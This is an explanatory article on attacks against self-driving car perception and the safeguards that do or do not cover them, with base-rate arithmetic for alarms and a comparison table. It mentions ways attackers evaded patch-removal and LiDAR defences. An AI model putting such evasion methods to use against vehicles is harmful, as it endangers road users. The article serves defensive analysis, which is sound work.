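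Some attacks leave nothing to test. The spot of sunlight from a mirror disappears when somebody lowers the mirror, and the recorded image would resemble ordinary glare. Gupta and Passerone also describe reflective patches that disrupt sign recognition only when a car's headlights strike them at night, so an inspector the next morning might see nothing wrong with the sign.

### What the records keep

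Detecting interference afterward depends on somebody having saved the data. Eight cameras that each take 30 two-megapixel pictures a second, at three bytes per pixel, produce 1.44 gigabytes a second, or about five terabytes an hour. A company will therefore compress the video or keep only short extracts, and compression can blur the fine detail of a calculated pattern. Most LiDAR sensors also discard the weaker echoes that could reveal jamming.

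A list of detected objects takes up far less space, but it's a poor record of an attack that hides something. If the software never detected a pedestrian, the list looks the same as if the road had been empty. Investigators of the Uber crash in Tempe could reconstruct the software's mistakes because the car had detected Elaine Herzberg and recorded each change in how it classified her.

An ordinary crash recorder stores values such as speed and braking for a few seconds around an impact, but no pictures. These values can show that the car didn't brake, but not why. The data recorder in the UN's new rules will help more if it stores what the sensors received.

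Most interference so far has led to stops rather than crashes, so it falls outside NHTSA's reporting order, which covers only crashes. The public knows about the 30 incidents in Denver because Waymo kept its own list and gave it to the police, and *The Denver Post* obtained the police report. The yearly reports under UN Regulation 155 go to the authority that approved the vehicle.

This makes it hard to tell whether the lack of confirmed attacks means that attacks don't happen or that nobody checks. If a car ran a stop sign because of a calculated pattern on the sign and hit someone, the crash report would probably record a missed sign, unless somebody thought to examine the sign and replay the images. The company also holds most of the evidence and has a stake in the answer, because a malfunction can lead to a recall, while an attack gives it someone else to blame.

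The Wuhan stoppage shows how little the public may learn about the cause of a stoppage. Police called it a "system malfunction", which could mean a failed server, a faulty update or a break-in at the data centre. A later press account described a lost connection, but the connection could have failed by itself or someone could have cut it. Only Baidu's server logs and the cars' own records could show what happened, and neither is public. Waymo's explanation of its stoppage in San Francisco was easier to believe, partly because anyone could confirm that the power had gone out.

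### Why most alarms would be false

An obvious remedy is to have the car itself watch for attacks. Suppose that a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in only 0.1% of harmless encounters, and that one encounter in a million is an attack. In a billion encounters there are 1,000 attacks, and the detector catches 990 of them. The other 999,999,000 encounters are harmless, but 0.1% of them, or 999,999, also set off the alarm. The share of alarms that are real is:

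990 / (990 + 999,999) ≈ 0.001

About 999 in 1,000 alarms are false, even though the detector is very accurate, because harmless encounters are so much more common than deliberate interference.

In a laboratory test where half the pictures were attacks, 99.9% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A published accuracy figure is therefore little help in judging how far to trust an alarm on the road, unless it comes with the false alarm rate and an estimate of how common attacks are. For half of the alarms in the example to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million.

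A fleet with two million encounters a day would have two attacks and about 2,000 false alarms. At three minutes per alarm, employees would spend 100 hours a day checking them. If the cars stopped at every alarm instead, the detector would cause about 2,000 needless stops a day, which is more disruption than the man in Denver caused in three months.

One in a million is an average, however, and attacks are not spread evenly. Every car that passes an altered sign is under attack, so alarms from several cars at one place should be much stronger evidence than a single alarm. In the example, one alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 990 (99% divided by 0.1%). If alarms were independent, a second one at the same sign would raise the probability to about 50%, and a third to 99.9%.

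False alarms at one sign aren't independent, because the same hedge or peeling paint sets them off. Suppose a sign that has caused one false alarm causes another in half of later passes. The second alarm then only doubles the odds of an attack, and the probability is still about one in 500. The company would do better to send someone to look at the sign.

Attacks may be more common among crashes at stop signs than among ordinary drives past them, since an attacker chooses a place where an error does harm. If one such crash in 1,000 involved an attack, the same alarm in the car's log would make an attack about as likely as not. But that rate is invented, and to estimate the real one, investigators would have to check many crashes for signs of interference.

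## Which safeguards cover both causes, and which cover only one?

A car that misreads a stop sign has a few seconds to correct the error, long before anyone can tell whether an attacker or a hedge blocking the sign caused it. The most useful safeguards therefore work whatever the cause. Many others reduce errors from one cause but do nothing about errors from the other, or make them slightly worse.

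### Harder training

Engineers can prepare a model for bad conditions by training it on images of snow, glare and darkness, or on clean photographs with artificial noise and blur added. Michaelis and colleagues, whose object detectors did badly on degraded images, also tried a simple remedy. They restyled the training images to look like artworks, which makes surface texture a less reliable clue, and the detectors then performed much better on degraded images.

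Adversarial training uses calculated changes instead of random ones:

minimise over θ the average of [ the largest J(f(x + δ), y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

θ stands for the model's parameters, and the part in brackets is the attacker's problem from the section on signs. For each training image, the computer finds the worst change no larger than ε and adjusts the model to cope with it. If the search takes ten steps, training takes about eleven times as long, but the finished model runs as fast as before. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues, who reviewed 237 papers on attacks and defences, rate the method high for speed in use and low for coping with new attacks.

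Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on normal data, as with the trajectory model that did 3% worse. Suppose a fleet passes two million signs a day and misreads one in 100,000, or 20 a day. If adversarial training increases these errors by 3%, the fleet makes 0.6 more a day. Now suppose a sticker on a sign with 1,000 passes a day works half the time, and the training halves its success rate. This prevents 250 errors a day while the sticker is up. The training reduces total errors only if such a sticker is up on more than about one day in 400.

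### Guarantees for small patches

Certified robustness is a mathematical proof that no change of a given type and size can alter a model's output. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues discuss PatchCleanser, a 2022 method that covers part of the image with a blank mask and classifies the rest. It repeats this with the mask in different positions until it has covered every place a patch could be. At least one mask hides the patch completely, and a second round of masks helps identify the answer that the patch did not influence. If the classifier gives the correct label under every pair of masks, the attacker's pattern cannot change the output.

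The guarantee covers patches of up to 2% of the image. If a sign 60 cm wide fills the image, 2% is a square about 8.5 cm wide. An attacker can get around the guarantee with a larger sticker or several separate ones. The method should also help with a leaf or a spot of mud, but not with fog, which covers the whole image. With 36 mask positions, for example, the classifier must run at least 36 times per image. The tests used general image collections, not pictures from a moving car.

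Dede and colleagues also considered formal verification, which tries to prove properties of the model itself. In 2021 they judged it premature for cars because it scales poorly to large networks.

### Defences that attackers learned to avoid

Some defences look for a patch and remove it before the detector processes the image. Local Gradient Smoothing tones down areas where brightness changes sharply, because early patches had such areas. Segment-and-Complete finds the outline of a patch and masks it. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *AdROD* that both fail against attackers who adapt. Smooth-textured patches get past the first method, and realistic patches with irregular shapes get past the second, which its designers built mainly for square patches with fine texture.

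Sato and colleagues likewise got past LiDAR's pulse fingerprinting with a denser flood of pulses. In each case the defence followed a fixed rule, and the attacker only had to find an input the rule did not cover.

AdROD changes the detector itself for every image. A small network turns random numbers into slight changes to the weights of an ordinary trained detector, producing a set of different detectors. Each one also transforms the image in its own way, and the software combines their findings. Even an attacker who knows the whole design doesn't know the random numbers, and so has no fixed model to calculate a pattern against. Wu and colleagues trained the system only on normal images, so it doesn't depend on a list of known attacks. It did better than five other defences, and in a simulator it let a car stop safely at a stop sign with an adversarial patch on it.

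The main drawback is computing time. On a small computer of the kind that robots carry, one detector processed 66.9 images a second and ten generated detectors only 5.4. At 50 km/h, a car would travel 21 centimetres between images with one detector and 2.6 metres with ten. Wu and colleagues therefore offer a second mode that runs a single detector and switches on the others when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This trigger works for both causes, since either low sun or a patch can make a tracked sign disappear. But it doesn't work if a patch hides the sign from the start, because the tracker never picks up the sign.

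The system also protects only against attacks on real objects, such as hiding or mislabelling them. A projected pedestrian is outside its threat model.

### Which sensor to believe

A car that fuses data from two sensors can accept an object if either sensor reports it, or only if both do. Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss 1% of real objects, each report a false object in 0.1% of cases, and fail independently.

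| Rule | Real objects missed | False objects accepted | To hide an object, an attacker must fool | To create one, an attacker must fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.01% | 0.2% | Both sensors | One sensor |
| Both sensors must agree | 2% | 0.0001% | One sensor | Both sensors |

Missing a pedestrian is worse than braking for nothing, so it makes sense to let either sensor trigger the brakes. But then an attacker can stop the car with only a projector or a laser. With three sensors and a rule that two must agree, an attacker has to fool two sensors either to trigger the brakes or to prevent braking. The percentages apply only to chance failures, because an attacker can make several sensors fail together.

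Sensor fusion does little to keep the vehicle from misreading traffic signs, since only the camera can read them. It helps when a sensor breaks, provided the software doesn't treat the missing data as empty road.

### Does the object behave like an object?

Real objects don't suddenly appear in the middle of the road. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposed using motion to expose false LiDAR objects, because earlier defences examined each point cloud without using the previous ones. In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) tracked clusters of points from frame to frame instead of relying on a detector's bounding boxes. On recorded drives, their method caught more than 85% of spoofing attacks with a false positive rate below 10%, better than two earlier defences.

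Even a false positive rate of a few per cent is too high if the software deletes every suspicious object, because a child who steps out from behind a parked van also appears suddenly. It is safer for the car to keep the object and slow down until the next few frames show whether it is real. An attacker could then delay the car, but couldn't use the check to make it ignore a person. An attacker who knows about the check could also make a fake car approach gradually, though they would have to control the false points for longer.

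### What the map says

Dede and colleagues recommend comparing each sign with a stored map. The car can then stop at a mapped stop sign even if snow, a bag or a sticker hides it, so this is one of the few safeguards that work about equally well for both causes. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues describe a related method, Time-Travel, which compares the camera image with earlier pictures of the same place and caught every adversarial sign in their tests.

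The main gap is temporary signs, which the map may not include. If the camera and the map disagree, the car can obey the stricter one. Tape that makes a 35 mph sign look like 85 then has no effect, and the car still obeys a new 25 mph sign at road works. But it also obeys a false stop sign, so this rule again makes it easier to stop the car than to speed it up.

The comparison also depends on the satellite position and the map. A false position could make the car look up the wrong street, and someone who alters the map on the company's server alters it for every car. Dede and colleagues also suggest signs that identify themselves electronically. Road authorities would have to install and maintain them, and the car would still need to stop at a sign whose transmitter has a flat battery.

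### Alarms

A runtime detector doesn't correct an error but warns that the input may be unreliable. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026), in *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, compared two models that process the same camera image, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. A detection counts as consistent if both models give it the same label and nearly the same place. With a as the consistent share of the first model's detections and b as the consistent share of the second's, the score is:

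C = 2ab / (a + b)

Suppose the first model reports ten objects, the second reports eight, and six match. The matched share is 0.6 for the first model (a) and 0.75 for the second (b), and the harmonic mean of the two (C) is 0.67. If an attack makes the first model report 40 objects while the second still reports eight, and only four match, C falls to 0.17. The software raises an alarm when C is below a chosen limit. Chen and colleagues note that a limit of 0.75 would flag normal images, while 0.2 would let attacks through.

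Researchers attacked 11 models using 1,000 road images and tested 30 pairs. Their detector scored 99.9% on separating normal images from attacked ones, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. One attack cut its target model's accuracy score from 30.2 to 0.18 and a similar outline model's from 19.8 to 1.5, but the two models failed in different ways, so their outputs still disagreed.

Those results are for attacks designed against one of the two models. C would stay high if a pattern misled both models in the same way, or if snow hid a sign from both. But when the models disagree, the alarm is useful whatever the cause.

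*AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector trained to recognise particular attacks. It compares images from three overlapping cameras with each other and with those from the moment before, and labels them as normal or as one of three attacks: sound waves that disturb a camera's stabiliser and blur the picture, electromagnetic interference that adds coloured stripes, or small pixel changes that create ghost objects. In a simulator, these attacks cut the scores of two end-to-end driving programs by up to 99%.

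AD² labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly and took 0.16 milliseconds for each, during which a car at 50 km/h moves about two millimetres. That delay is negligible, but the perfect score doesn't rule out frequent false alarms. Only 1,780 of the samples were normal, so by the same reasoning as for failure-free miles, finding no false alarms shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 0.17%. At 20 images a second, a rate at that limit would mean about one false alarm every 30 seconds. An older detector in the same test mislabelled 2.5% of normal samples, which would mean one every two seconds.

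Software would do better to count alarms over several seconds than to act only on several in a row. Sahu and colleagues found that blurring every eleventh image, or about two a second, cut one program's score from 100 to 36, and such an attack never sets off two alarms in a row.

Sahu and colleagues also tested AD² on the same three attacks they used to train it, and they assumed that the attacker doesn't know about the detector. They argue that adapting the sound or the interference precisely enough to evade it would be difficult. That seems plausible, though less so for the pixel changes. They also cite a 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods for detecting adversarial examples. A loose camera or a bad cable might blur or stripe the image too, and the detector would then give a useful warning but label the fault as an attack. Even without such faults,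 most alarms would be false because attacks are so rare.

### Updates and the car's own network

A car can check an update's signature before installing it, which keeps out files that were damaged in transit or deliberately altered. Secure boot repeats the check each time the computer starts, so it also covers changes made after installation. Neither check stops a faulty file that the company has signed, such as Waymo's school-bus update.

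Dede and colleagues list 16 countermeasures to a rogue update, including limited access rights, protected logs and a fixed procedure for approving changes, but give no measurements for any of them. Requiring two people to approve a release would make an insider's attack harder and might also catch an honest mistake.

A company can also send an update to a few cars first, which catches obvious faults from either cause. If new software ignored pedestrians, a trial on 30 cars with staff on board would probably reveal it within a day. Subtler faults would go undetected. About 3,000 Waymo cars received 12 citations in the seven weeks after the school-bus update, so at that rate a trial group of 30 would have averaged 0.12 citations over the same period.

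Inside the car, each message can carry a code that proves which component sent it, so a tampered part can't easily pass for a genuine one. An intrusion detection system looks for unusual traffic. If the speed sensor normally sends 100 messages a second and the network suddenly carries 200, something else is probably sending the extra ones, though the sensor could also be faulty. An attacker who takes over the sensor's own computer and keeps the normal timing is much harder to detect. Neither safeguard detects a sticker, because the camera sends a genuine picture of it.

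### When the safeguard is to stop

Many of these safeguards require a decision about what the car should do once it can't rely on its data. Sahu and colleagues suggest a safe halt. This usually limits the harm from a malfunction, since a car with a failed camera is less dangerous when it isn't moving. But an attacker who can't mislead the car could still stop it by setting off the alarm. The driving programs that Wong and colleagues tested already stopped for a patch more readily than they swerved for one.

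Stopping in the lane requires the least of the car, because it only has to brake. Whether it is safe depends on the traffic behind. If the driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s², they need about 37 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 106 metres from 100 km/h. A car that stops just around a bend on a fast road may not be visible from that far away.

In Wuhan, one passenger's screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came, and the passenger pressed the emergency button and eventually got out alone, according to the Los Angeles Times. *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts Baidu's fleet in the city at more than 1,000 cars, while the Los Angeles Times puts it in the hundreds. A company can plan to collect one stopped car quickly, but probably not a tenth or more of its local fleet at once.

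A stopped car may not stay in a stable state either. On 4 July 2026, heavy traffic and unplanned road closures after a fireworks show trapped Waymo cars in San Francisco. Waymo confirmed to reporters that some ran out of power while they waited and needed towing, according to 箫雨 in *美国自动驾驶出租车独立日趴窝Waymo回应：拥堵干扰正常运营*. Trock (2026) reports in *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* that the cars blocked traffic for hours. Nobody had attacked them, but an attacker could cause the same result by blocking a street for long enough.

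Pulling over removes the car from traffic, but the car needs to know where the kerb is and what is in the way. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. According to the company's recall filing, the software had wrongly classified the crash as a collision from the side. Staying where it was would have been safer. Pulling over is therefore a good response to a lost network connection, but not when the car's perception is in doubt.

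Continuing with reduced function means driving more slowly or with the remaining sensors, at least until the car reaches a better place to stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, which helps whether the danger is fog or a jammed LiDAR. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues report that SpecGuard, a system that keeps drones on their mission when someone feeds their sensors false signals, recovered in 92% of cases while using 15% more computing. Roads are more crowded than the sky, so this is only weak evidence for cars. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars crossed thousands of junctions without working traffic signals, which shows that a fleet can cope with losing them, although many cars stalled.

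Caution can also keep a car from finishing its route. Interfuser, one of the two programs that Sahu and colleagues attacked, has a safety controller that limits what the car may do. On the test route it resisted many of the attacks better than the other program, but with no attack it stopped needlessly so often that it ran out of time after 74% of the route. Under continuous blurring it still scored only 1.47 out of 100.

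The best response seems to depend on what has failed. If only the connection is lost, the car can drive on to a safe place, which is the aim of China's rules on lost communications. If one sensor is unreliable, the car can slow down and use the others. If someone may have altered the driving software, the car should stop at once, preferably on the command of a separate computer, because otherwise that same software would choose where to park. A company can also limit a roadside attack by routing its other cars around any spot where a car has stopped for no clear reason.

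The table shows how far each safeguard covers each cause. The entries for software and fleet attacks assume the attacker has not also taken over the safeguard.

| Safeguard | Chance fault | Functional insufficiency | Roadside attack | Software or fleet attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on degraded images | No | Yes, for conditions like those in training | A little | No |
| Adversarial training | No | Mixed: helps with noise, can hurt in fog | Attacks like those in training | No |
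| Certified robustness | No | Small marks only | Patches within the proven size | No |
| Randomly varied detectors | No | Possibly | Patches that hide or change real objects | No |
| Sensor fusion | Yes, if a sensor fails | Yes, unless conditions affect all sensors | Partly: depends on the voting rule | No |
| Consistency over time | Single bad frames | Short gaps in detection | Fakes that move implausibly | Sudden false values only |
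| Map comparison | Partly, if the camera fails | Hidden permanent signs | Altered or covered permanent signs | No, if the attacker changes the map |
| Runtime detectors | Sometimes | When models disagree | Known attacks, less so adaptive ones | Altered camera images only |
| Signatures and secure boot | Damaged files | No | No | Yes, unless the attacker can sign or poison the data |
| Network intrusion detection | Some faulty units | No | No | Unusual messages |
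| Trial release to a few cars | Obvious software errors | Obvious new weaknesses | No | Obvious tampering |
| Safe stop | Yes, if the car notices the fault | Only if the car notices | Can be the attacker's aim | Limits harm to one car, but can block a city if many stop |
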